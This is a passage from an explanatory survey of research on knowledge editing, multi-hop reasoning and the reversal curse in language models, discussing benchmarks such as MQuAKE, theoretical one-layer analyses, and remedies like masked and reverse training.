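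Written-out reasoning helped little in these tests, but GPT-J is a small early model that gained nothing from it even before the edits. Newer models that reason over facts in their prompt do very well on the same benchmark, MQuAKE. In *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter open model, to pick out the relevant facts in its prompt and reason from them step by step. It averaged 90.2%, even though some prompts also contained irrelevant facts. ROME averaged 8.84% with the same base model. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) raised the average to 95.48% by also rewarding correct intermediate steps. Both versions were trained on other MQuAKE questions, so the format was familiar, but their scores show that the questions themselves are not too hard.

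RippleEdits, which Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests a wider range of consequences. For each of about 5,000 edits, it checks facts that should change as a result and facts that should stay the same. Editing methods that changed the model's weights did not update the related facts consistently, and a simple method that put the edit in the prompt did best. RippleEdits also separates two kinds of compositional test, which changes how MQuAKE's scores should be read.

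### Where the new fact sits in the chain

Consider again the edit that makes Paris the capital of England. A two-hop question can use this fact as its last step or as its first:

- "The city where the Louvre stands is the capital of which country?" The model has to get from the Louvre to Paris, which it already knew, and from Paris to England, which is new. The answer is the object that the edit has just written.
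- "On which island is the country whose capital is Paris?" Here the edited fact comes first, and its new object, England, is only the bridge entity. The answer, Great Britain, appears nowhere in the edit.

A fine-tuned model may get the Louvre question right without combining any facts, because training has made it more likely to write "England" when a question asks which country has a certain capital. The same tendency produces a wrong answer to the island question.

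Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured the two kinds separately on MQuAKE with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi fine-tuned the models more thoroughly than in the 2023 experiment, training small added matrices in every layer on the edit sentence and six rewordings. The fine-tuned models were right 81% to 89% of the time when the question ended in the new object, but each was right only 30% of the time when the new object was the bridge. The unedited models were right 51% to 54% of the time on those same bridge chains with their original facts.

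The wrong answers to the bridge questions are consistent with a habit of answering with the new object. Between 25% and 56% of them were the new object, depending on the model and the training method. For example, when asked for the head of state of a person's new country, a model would answer "Japan".

Most questions in MQuAKE end in the new object. In Shi's two-hop test set for Qwen2.5, 241 of the 300 cases do. A score of 81% on those and 30% on the other 59, the bridge questions, averages to 71%, which is what fine-tuning gets on the mixed set. The mixed score can rise without progress on the bridge questions. CaKE, an editor that adds practice questions written by another language model, scored 73% to 75% on the mixed set, while plain fine-tuning scored 67% to 71%. On the bridge questions, CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

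Wu and colleagues had made a similar count in 2025. In 1,852 of MQuAKE's 3,000 standard test cases, which include longer chains, the object of one of the edits is also the final answer. Methods that put the facts in the prompt can also benefit from this, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. RAE, one such method, averaged 78.77% over the whole test and 94.98% on the cases where an edit contained the answer.

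The mix has the opposite effect on locate-then-edit methods. AlphaEdit scored 46% to 53% on Shi's bridge questions, close to the unedited models' scores on their own facts. But it scored 2% to 12% when the question didn't name the subject of the edited fact and the model had to find it through another fact, as with Paris in the Louvre question. Its score on the mixed set was therefore 10% to 19%. ROME showed the same pattern on GPT-J in experiments by He and colleagues. With edits to layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of two-hop questions when the edited fact came first and 3.9% when it came second.

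ROME's reliance on the subject's key explains the pattern. The island question contains the name "Paris", so it produces a key close to the one used in the edit. The Louvre question doesn't mention Paris, so it doesn't trigger the edited lookup in the same way. Fine-tuning depends less on one named subject and makes the model more likely to produce the new object in general.

He and colleagues could shift this balance by changing which layer they edited. Edits in layer 20 worked better when the edited fact was the second step (10.0%) than when it was the first (3.3%). Writing the same fact into six layers at once raised the score for second-step edits to 39.8%, but the model then kept only 17.0% of unrelated CounterFact facts, compared with 76.3% after a single edit in layer 5.

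MQuAKE's overall scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a model can reason from a new fact. They make fine-tuning look better than it is and locate-then-edit methods look worse. This probably explains part of ROME's 7.4% in the original study, although those tests also included longer chains and several edits at once. AlphaEdit's result on the bridge questions is more useful for explaining the failure, because it shows that a model can use an edited fact as a first step almost as well as a fact from its original training. Shi attributes fine-tuning's weakness on these questions to the form in which it writes the new object.

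### When both facts are new

MQuAKE's edits change facts about people and places that the model already knows, and the unedited facts in each chain come from its original training. A stricter test is to train the model on two new facts separately and see whether it can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this test with facts about invented people. An early version of the paper called the failure to combine the two facts the "two-hop curse", and the latest version adds important exceptions.

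The researchers made up 693 chains of the same form, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born, answered both with written-out reasoning and with the bare answer, so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243 chains, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop question.

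All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They could also combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step, that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer without writing out that step, their accuracy was no better than chance. For LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, the researchers could also measure the probability of the correct city. Throughout training, the loss on the correct answers was nearly the same as on answers shuffled at random among the questions. As with reversed facts about invented celebrities, there was no sign that the models had learned the correct answers even weakly.

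A model computes its answer layer by layer, so it cannot use the spouse's name to look up a city if the layers that store the city come before those that supply the name. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the chains should still be in a workable order, so bad ordering alone could not push accuracy down to chance. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation by training the marriages into the lower layers of LLaMA-3 and the birthplaces into higher ones, which should have put every chain in order, but the model still failed. Models also failed when given an extra training signal that rewarded them for representing the spouse at the right point in the question.

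Three changes to the set-up did produce correct answers without written-out reasoning:

- **Both facts in one training document.** LLaMA-3 then answered some of the two-hop questions. This is weak evidence that it combined the facts, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach a direct link from one to the other.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** The model answered some questions correctly even with the facts of ten other chains mixed in. Here it can look at both facts at once and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.
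- **One new fact and one old one.** The researchers taught LLaMA-3 that an invented person's favorite programming language is Scala, for instance, and asked who created that person's favorite language. The model already knew about Scala from its original training.

The third result is the strongest, because no training document could have linked the invented person to the creator of Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, LLaMA-3 recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, clearly above chance. On a version of the same test, Shi got 17% with LLaMA-3 and 11% with Qwen2.5. Both models answered about two thirds of the questions correctly when the real entity was named directly, so they used only a fraction of the facts they could recall when answering the two-hop questions.

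So a model can sometimes reason from a fact it learned in fine-tuning, even without writing out the steps. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form that no further step could use, the model should have failed the Scala questions as completely as the questions about Russ and Hay. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why it makes such a difference when the model knew one of the facts before fine-tuning.

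Writing out the reasoning also helps more with two-hop questions than with reversed ones. Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it can start the next lookup from Hay, so both steps run in the direction in which the facts were trained. A model can't reach the answer to a reversed question this way. The model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained to reason about invented people had to guess names and check each one, and it often failed.

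### Which answers should an edit change?

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues argued that edits often lack the definite consequences that multi-hop tests assume. A new belief can be consistent with many different revisions of the old ones, and the edit alone doesn't determine which revision is right.

In MQuAKE's own example, an edit makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*. The Scottish engineer James Watt died in 1819, and *WALL-E* is an animated film from 2008, so someone who learned this would most likely conclude that it was a different James Watt, who need not have worked for the University of Glasgow. The benchmark still accepts only "Beijing". Similarly, in the Paris example, if Paris is the capital of England, England may now include part of the European mainland, in which case "Great Britain" is no longer a complete answer. The test of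 unrelated facts also relies on Marseille still being in France, which isn't clear either.

This objection weakens any claim based on the absolute score for invented changes in MQuAKE or RippleEdits. A model that answers 30% of such questions "correctly" may not have got the other 70% wrong. Longer chains with several edits are most affected, because each step adds an assumption about what stays the same. The objection applies less to MQuAKE's real changes, such as Sunak becoming prime minister, because the facts determine who is married to the British prime minister.

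Paraphrase tests are hardly affected, because a reworded question is about the same fact as the edit. The experiments on invented people also remain valid. A model has no earlier information about Russ or Hay that conflicts with the new facts, and if Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

Shi's comparison on the bridge questions is also still largely valid, even though it uses invented changes. "Japan" is not a defensible answer to a question about a head of state, no matter how the surrounding facts are revised. AlphaEdit also scored nearly as well on these questions as the unedited models did with their own facts, whereas it should have done badly if the expected answers were mostly arbitrary.

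## The view that next-token training stores facts in one direction

When a model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob", the loss falls as "Bob" becomes more probable after "Alice's husband is". No term in the loss depends on the probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". One view is that this fully explains the reversal curse, because training strengthens the path from Alice to Bob and leaves the path from Bob to Alice unchanged.

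Berglund and colleagues sketched this argument when they named the effect. A training step on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. The size and direction of the step depend only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will later have to predict A from B. The step may therefore not add information about A to the representation of B, although doing so would make sense.

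Probability theory does connect the two predictions:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

A model that accurately estimates the probability of B after every name therefore has, in principle, all the information it needs for the reverse answer. But it would have to try each possible A and compare the results, which a single pass through its layers does not do. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a Gemini model to recall names one by one and check their descriptions, which is a rough version of this search.

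### Two couples in a one-layer model

A very small model makes the argument exact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, a different team from the one behind BAKE, analyse a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP. Suppose it trains on two facts: Alice's husband is Bob, and Carol's husband is Dan. Each name is one token, and so is each relation. The model reads a name and a relation, and gives every possible answer y a score:

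score(y) = ½ W[y, name] + ½ W[y, relation]

W is the output-value matrix, the product of two weight matrices, W_O and W_Vᵀ. The entry W[y, x] measures how much the token x in the input adds to the score of y as the next token. The researchers fix the attention weights at one half, so both input tokens count equally. A higher score means a higher probability.

Suppose first that training adjusts W directly, starting from zero, so each of the four names starts with probability ¼. One step on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises W[Bob, Alice] in proportion to 1 − ¼ = ¾ and lowers each of the other three entries in Alice's column in proportion to ¼. The relation's column changes in the same way. Bob's column stays at zero because a column changes only when its token is part of the input, and here "Bob" is only the answer. In longer texts, "Bob" is also input for predicting the words after it, but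 "Alice" may not be among those words.

A real transformer adjusts W_O and W_V separately, so the forward facts could alter Bob's column in W indirectly. That column is W_O multiplied by Bob's vector in W_V, and the forward facts change W_O even though they leave Bob's vector alone. Ma, Huang and colleagues therefore work out where long training leads, using an earlier result about gradient descent on such a product. Up to an overall scale, the product moves towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of size) among all matrices for which each right answer scores higher than every wrong one by a fixed margin.

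For the two couples, their general solution gives the following matrix, here multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. Columns are inputs and rows are outputs.

| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Carol** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Bob** | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Dan** | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The forward facts are in the lower left block, where a wife is the input and a husband the output. For "Alice's husband is", Bob gets 7 + 2 = 9 and each of the other names gets −3. (The factor of ½ scales all scores equally, so these sums leave it out.)

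The reverse question uses the relation "wife of", which the researchers represent as the exact opposite of "husband of", so its column is the "husband of" column with the signs changed. For "Bob's wife is", Alice and Carol each get 0 + 2 = 2, and Bob and Dan each get −2. The model has learned that the answer is one of the two wives, but not which one. To choose Alice, it would need W[Alice, Bob] to be larger than W[Carol, Bob], but both entries are in the upper right block, which is still all zeros.

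Ma, Huang and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of couples from two upwards. After training on forward facts alone, the margin between the right reverse answer and every other candidate of the same kind is exactly zero. The theorem assumes that:

- each name has a one-hot vector, with a single 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere;
- attention stays fixed at equal weights, and the matrices W_O and W_V are wide enough not to restrict W;
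- the vector for the reverse relation is the negative of the vector for the forward one;
- training takes small enough steps and brings the loss below 1, and the minimisation problem has only one solution.

The third assumption makes the task easier by giving the model the link between "husband" and "wife", yet the model still fails. The first assumption makes the task harder, because one-hot vectors for different names don't overlap, so a change to one name's vector cannot affect another name through shared components.

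The researchers also trained the one-layer model on ten couples, and the learned weights matched the predicted ones. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on forward facts about 100 random pairs of names. Its accuracy on the reverse questions stayed at about zero.

### From one layer to 24

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, had already reached a similar result by following the weights during training. Their one-layer transformer uses a single merged matrix instead of the product of two, and its weights start at zero. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds 1/M in the other, where M is the vocabulary size. This model doesn't even learn that the answer is a wife, because the relation token has no effect on the scores here. The result holds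 even if the training text gives many other facts in both directions.

They also study a simpler model that has no attention at all and predicts one token from another. It represents tokens by random vectors, which overlap slightly, so the result does not depend on one-hot vectors. For any number ε between 0 and 1, if the vectors are long enough, then with high probability

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

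With ε = 0.01, training could reduce the loss in the trained direction to a millionth of its starting value, and the reverse loss would still be at least 87% of its starting value.

To test whether this carries over to deeper networks, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on made-up tokens. The training text contained 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, the network learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the missing directions it did no better than a uniform guess. When the researchers gave it one token of each pair, its score for the other was large in every direction that had been in the training text and close to zero in the missing ones.

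The same mathematics predicts failure on two-hop questions. If a one-layer model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, the probability of C given A stays at or below 1/M unless the model writes out B first. This is consistent with the complete failure on Russ, Hay and the city of Showing, but not with LLaMA-3's partial success when one of the two facts was old. These results about small models therefore don't establish limits on large pretrained ones.

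### Which tokens the model predicts from which

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat reversal as one case of a wider problem. The probability of a two-token text can be split in two ways:

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

The joint probability of two tokens can be written as P(x₁)P(x₂ | x₁) or as P(x₂)P(x₁ | x₂). These products are equal for a true probability distribution, but not necessarily for a trained network's estimates. Next-token training fits only the first product, so a model can fit it perfectly and still have a useless estimate of P(x₁ | x₂). The probability of a text of D tokens can be factored in D! ways, one for each order of the tokens, and next-token training fits only the left-to-right order.

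Their proposed remedy is to train on all of these orders. For each training text, the procedure picks a masking rate at random between 0 and 100%, hides that share of the tokens, and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. The varying rate matters for names that are several tokens long, because the model can guess a partly hidden name from the tokens still visible. If training hides each token with a fixed probability of 15%, it hides all of a four-token name about once in 2,000 times (0.15⁴). If the rate is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, training hides the whole name one time in five, because the average of the rate's fourth power is 1/5.

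Kitouni and colleagues compared this masked training with next-token training on increasingly realistic data:

| Test | Next-token: forward | Next-token: reverse | Masked: forward | Masked: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of made-up token sequences | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Names and birth dates of 10,000 invented people | 100% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Facts from Wikipedia passages | 14% | 4.3% | 11% | 7.9% |

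The contrast on the first two tests is as sharp as the argument predicts. On Wikipedia passages, both models score poorly, and masked training gains less than four points in reverse while losing three in the forward direction. Mistral, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, reached 21% forward and 5.2% in reverse after next-token fine-tuning on the same passages. Its reverse score was about the same when fine-tuning began, so its few correct reverse answers probably came from its original training.

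Masked training is also slower. For the invented people, the reverse score was still rising long after the forward score had reached 100%. Kitouni and colleagues say this is because filling in arbitrary gaps is far harder than predicting one token ahead.

Next-token training on extra copies with all the tokens in reverse order left the reverse score at 0%, both on the pairs of token sequences and on the birth dates. A model trained on such copies learns to produce a name from its last token to its first, but the question requires the name in its normal order. Reversing the order of whole names, while keeping the tokens within each name in order, solved the first test. The failure therefore depends on which tokens the model has learned to predict and which tokens it predicts them from.

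### Which training texts affect an answer

These experiments use small models or late fine-tuning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence about the original training of models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding one more copy of a text to the training data would change the probability of a given answer. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training texts consistently mentioned the first president before naming Washington.

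The researchers then wrote texts about invented facts, which the models could not already know. For the test sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", they measured how different texts would affect the probability of the name. Rewordings that kept the name at the end had consistently high influence, while texts that put the name first had much less. Removing the words about the presidency from the reversed texts made almost no difference, so their remaining influence came from the appearance of the name rather than the fact about him.

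The effect also appears in translation. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly gave an English passage followed by its Mandarin version. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order reduced influence by at least a factor of ten. In their printed example, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so following it with the English added little.

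They suggest an explanation based on layer depth. A transformer processes its input from the lowest layer upwards and works out the details of its prediction in the top layers. "George Washington" therefore uses weights in the lower layers when it is part of the input and weights in the upper layers when it is the answer. These layers share no weights, so an update to one set does not directly change the other.

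Influence functions only approximate the effect of small changes around the final weights. Grosse and colleagues point out that a model could still learn to generalise across word orders over a whole training run, through changes that the method misses. The direct training experiments make this less likely, at least for new facts.

### The transformer, the causal mask or the training objective?

People often blame the reversal curse on "autoregressive transformers" without separating three possible causes: the transformer architecture, the causal mask that hides later words, and the training objective.

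The transformer architecture is the easiest explanation to rule out. The simplest model that Zhu and colleagues studied has no attention layer and still fails in reverse, while a transformer can succeed if it is trained differently. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GLM, a transformer that supports two kinds of training, on Berglund and colleagues' invented people. After next-token training, the 2-billion-parameter version answered 69% of questions in the trained order and none in reverse. After training to fill in blanked-out stretches of text, it answered 72% in the trained order and 88% in reverse. The same change in training raised the 10-billion-parameter version's score in reverse from 0% to 74%. Kitouni and colleagues also found that their results held when they used one architecture for all the training objectives.

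The GLM comparison can't separate the effect of the causal mask from that of the training objective, because a model that fills in blanks can also see the words after the gap. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, varied the two separately. They trained Gemma-3, an autoregressive model from Google, on texts that contained each fact twice, first with some words hidden and then in full. The causal mask stayed in place, but when the first copy hid the name and showed the description, the model had already read the description before it had to predict the name in the second copy. They also trained BERT, an older model without a causal mask, to fill in hidden words. In another version of each experiment, they never hid A, the item that comes first in the training sentence.

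The table gives the results for the invented people. Half of the facts appeared in both directions in training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one direction.

| Model and training | Causal mask? | Must predict A from B? | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, next-token training on plain text | Yes | No | near 0% |
| Gemma-3, masked copy first | Yes | Yes | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3, masked copy first, A never hidden | Yes | No | 0% |
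| BERT, filling in hidden words | No | Yes | 86.4% |
| BERT, filling in hidden words, A never hidden | No | No | 0% |

In every row, the outcome depends on whether training required the model to predict A with B in its input, not on the causal mask. Gemma-3 can learn to answer in reverse even though it has the mask, and BERT, which has no causal mask, can still fail. The difference between 45.0% and 86.4% is weak evidence about the mask's effect, because the two models also differ in size, age and original training.

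Gemma-3's successful training still used the ordinary next-token loss, but on text arranged differently. The failure therefore comes from using that loss on text in which A always precedes B, not from the loss alone. This is close to the view that the text itself is the cause.

In these experiments, models learn the reverse direction only if they predict A from B in training, but that isn't always enough. In a test with made-up entities, a model without a causal mask learned the reverse direction reliably when training sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B, but not when it hid only A.

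### Could shared weights carry an update both ways?

The main objection is that although the loss may measure only how well the model predicts B given A, a step that lowers it changes weights that the model also uses for other questions. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out a model that stores A and B symmetrically, so that learning one direction would teach it the other.

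The one-layer transformer of Zhu and colleagues shows what this would take. It uses the same vector for a token as input and as output. If u_A and u_B are the vectors for A and B, and S is the matrix between them, then

weight from A to B = u_Aᵀ S u_B

weight from B to A = u_Bᵀ S u_A

If S were symmetric, the two weights would always be equal, so any training step that raised one would raise the other. The architecture can therefore represent a two-way link. But a symmetric S would link every pair of words in both directions, so a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to continue "tall is" with "John". Zhu and colleagues raise the same problem with loss functions that treat both directions alike.

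A better learner would store facts symmetrically, but only for relations that have an inverse. Defenders of the one-direction view argue that next-token training gives a model no reason to do this. When the training text states a fact in both directions, two separate entries fit it just as well as one shared entry, and when the text states only one direction, a single entry is enough.

The experiments support this reply. In the hardest test, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 made-up entities. All but 200 of the facts appeared in both directions, so the model could have learned that these relations are reversible. With next-token training, it still almost never produced the 200 missing reverse answers. Even the models that learned to answer in reverse seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

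Sharing weights helps in some models, but only after training has created a link from B to A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that masked training on "A is B" teaches a model to fill a gap to the left of B, whereas the reverse question puts the gap to its right. In a one-layer masked model, the same weights serve both positions, so what the model learns about predicting A from B carries over to the new word order. Next-token training on "A is B" never teaches a model to predict A from B.

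The objection does defeat the strongest version of the view, Kitouni and colleagues' claim that the failure is inherent to the next-token objective. Ma, Huang and colleagues got their one-layer model to answer in reverse with the same loss and no reversed facts, by adding statements that link each name to itself. Next-token training can therefore fill the upper right block of the matrix, but training on forward facts alone does not lead it to do so.

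### Edits and reworded questions

The gradient argument applies directly to fine-tuning, but a ROME edit is one-way for a separate, related reason. When ROME makes Paris the capital of England, it changes what the key for Paris returns, but nothing links the key for England to Paris. The edit would be just as one-way in a network originally trained on both directions, so ROME's near-zero scores on BAKE's open reverse questions are not independent evidence about next-token training.

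The view explains much less about reworded questions, because these ask for B after A, as the training did. In the model with two couples, a reworded relation such as "spouse of" would be a new token. If its column in the matrix is all zeros, the scores for "Alice's spouse is" come from Alice's column alone: 7 for Bob, −1 for Alice and Carol, and −5 for Dan. Bob still has the highest score, but his lead falls from 12 points to 8. The model would also answer "Bob" if the new token meant "sister of", so it overuses the trained answer rather than failing to give it when the question is reworded.

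This view fits the general pattern that edits survive rewording far better than reversal, and the high influence Grosse and colleagues found for reworded texts. It does not explain why rewording causes any failures. Moving a ROME edit to a later layer made GPT-J fail most of He and colleagues' reworded questions, even though the subject still came before the object. The view also does not explain why Shi's fine-tuned models did well when a chain of facts ended in the new object but badly when they had to reason onwards from it, since every step in those chains ran forwards.

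## The view that the training text lacks the missing forms

Edited models fail some reworded questions even though the subject still comes before the object, so the direction of training can't be the whole explanation. A second view is that a model learns a fact only in the forms in which its training text states it. It would then fail on new wordings, reversed questions and combinations with other facts because the text lacked those forms. If this is right, adding one form to the text should fix only the questions that use that form.

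### One biography or five

Web text is unsuitable for testing this view because nobody can list every form in which it states a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore generated biographies of 100,000 invented people for Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and city of work. A program produced each sentence by filling in one of about 50 templates.

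They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who had not appeared in any training question. Every question gave a person's name and asked for an attribute, the same order as in the biographies.

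| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with different wordings and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but could not answer questions about it. A model with 682 million parameters, which was trained on the biographies 1,350 times, did no better. Questions about the date of birth, which always came straight after the name, were a partial exception, with 33% answered correctly. Shuffling the same sentences five times helped more than rewording them five times in a fixed order.

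To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the model's hidden state. They probed the models just before each attribute in the biographies. When a model had been trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the last word before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, for example predicting Meta for someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT. When a model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them, because the model had linked each attribute to the name itself.

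A model can learn the single biographies without linking the name alone to the employer. If it predicts the employer from the name, birth date and university together, it gets the same low loss as a model that uses only the name, but it can't answer a question that gives only the name. This explains how a model can fail on a reworded question that keeps the original order.

However, not every fact needs its own varied text. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and left the original people with one. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the added people only. Its accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies.

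The strict form of the coverage view is therefore wrong for rewording, because a model can learn from well-covered facts how to store poorly covered ones. But models that see many other facts in both directions still fail to reverse the facts they have seen in only one direction.

### From the attributes back to the name

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li reversed the questions to ask for the person's name. The questions ranged from the hardest, which gave only a date of birth, to the easiest, which gave all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero on all of them, even when the researchers mixed reversed questions about half of the people into the original training text, and when they used larger models and data on up to 5 million people.

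One failed version had five varied biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. The name therefore often came after several attributes, as in the reverse order, but the model could copy it from the start of the biography, so training never required it to recall the name from the attributes.

Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first mention of the name to a later sentence, so that the model had to predict the name from the attributes before it. A text therefore covers a question only if the model has to produce the answer before seeing it in that text. Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments with masked text point to the same condition.

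GPT-4 shows a similar pattern on texts that always appear in one order. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It was much better at recalling the previous verse in the Bible, where verse numbers appear sometimes before and sometimes after the verse. GPT-4 wrote down the number of the given verse, subtracted one and recalled the verse with the new number. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for this reason. They treat the GPT-4 results only as illustrations, because they could not inspect the model's training data.

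They also argue, too broadly, that models trained to fill in hidden words can't solve the problem, since their own BERT-style model failed even on many questions in the usual direction. Their training hid 15% of the words, so the model could usually guess a hidden word from its neighbour, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", without using the person's name. Kitouni and colleagues trained masked models with a varying share of the text hidden, and these models did learn to answer in reverse.

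### Picking the answer from a list

Models that can't produce a reversed answer can sometimes recognise it. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented people. They then asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with four options. The results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 are typical:

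| Order in the training text | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name, then description | Name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | Description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description, then name | Name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%. The open-question scores measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response, so a few points can come from common words.

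In the second row, the model almost never produces the right name but picks it from the list 78.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model understands that the name and description belong together and only has trouble recalling the name. But the list contains the names, so the model can go from name to description, the direction it was trained in, as in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

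The lower half of the table supports this simpler explanation. When the description came first in training, the model's choices were close to guessing. If the model had stored a link that works in both directions, the options should have helped equally in both orders. The model also cannot be choosing the name it has most often seen near the description, because the two appeared together in both sets of texts.

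The last row is the strangest, because the model could name the person from the description when asked directly but mostly chose wrongly when the right name was among the options. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question gave a description and the options were names, 70% to 97% of the facts they wrote began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton. The list of names had prompted it to start from a name, and it had not learned to link names to these descriptions in training.

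A model can therefore store a fact in the direction that a question needs and still fail to use it, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact was never stored. A model may also pick the right answer from a list without having stored the reverse link. The last row is also evidence against a simple coverage view, because the training text did go from the description to the name. Training for 20 passes instead of 3 left the choices close to guessing. Adding multiple-choice questions about other people to the training text helped only with questions about those people. Lin and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to rewrite the training documents so that names come first.

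### Training on reversed text

A program can also create the missing order without understanding the text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. In their example, a sentence about Tom Cruise begins "Cruise was born" and ends "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Reversing it word by word puts the mother before the son but also turns her name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", the same problem that Kitouni and colleagues had with reversed tokens.

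To avoid this, the researchers used software that detects names and kept the words within each name in their normal order. The reversed sentence begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends "born was Cruise". Another version takes less computation because it doesn't use a name detector. It cuts the text into chunks of random length, up to k tokens, and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words inside them. The cuts change each time the model trains on the text, so most names stay whole at least some of the time if k is large enough.

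On pairs of made-up names with five words each, models with ordinary training scored 0% when tested in reverse. Training with text reversed word by word scored 2%, but reversing the text while keeping each name whole scored 100%. Reversing the order of random chunks scored 22.7% with chunks of up to two words and 100% with chunks of up to five.

The models' abilities closely followed the form of the text in the tests on invented biographies. The questions gave either all six attributes or only the date of birth.

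| Training | Full name from all attributes | Last name from all attributes | Full name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Also reversed word by word | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Also reversed with names whole | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Also reversed in random chunks | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

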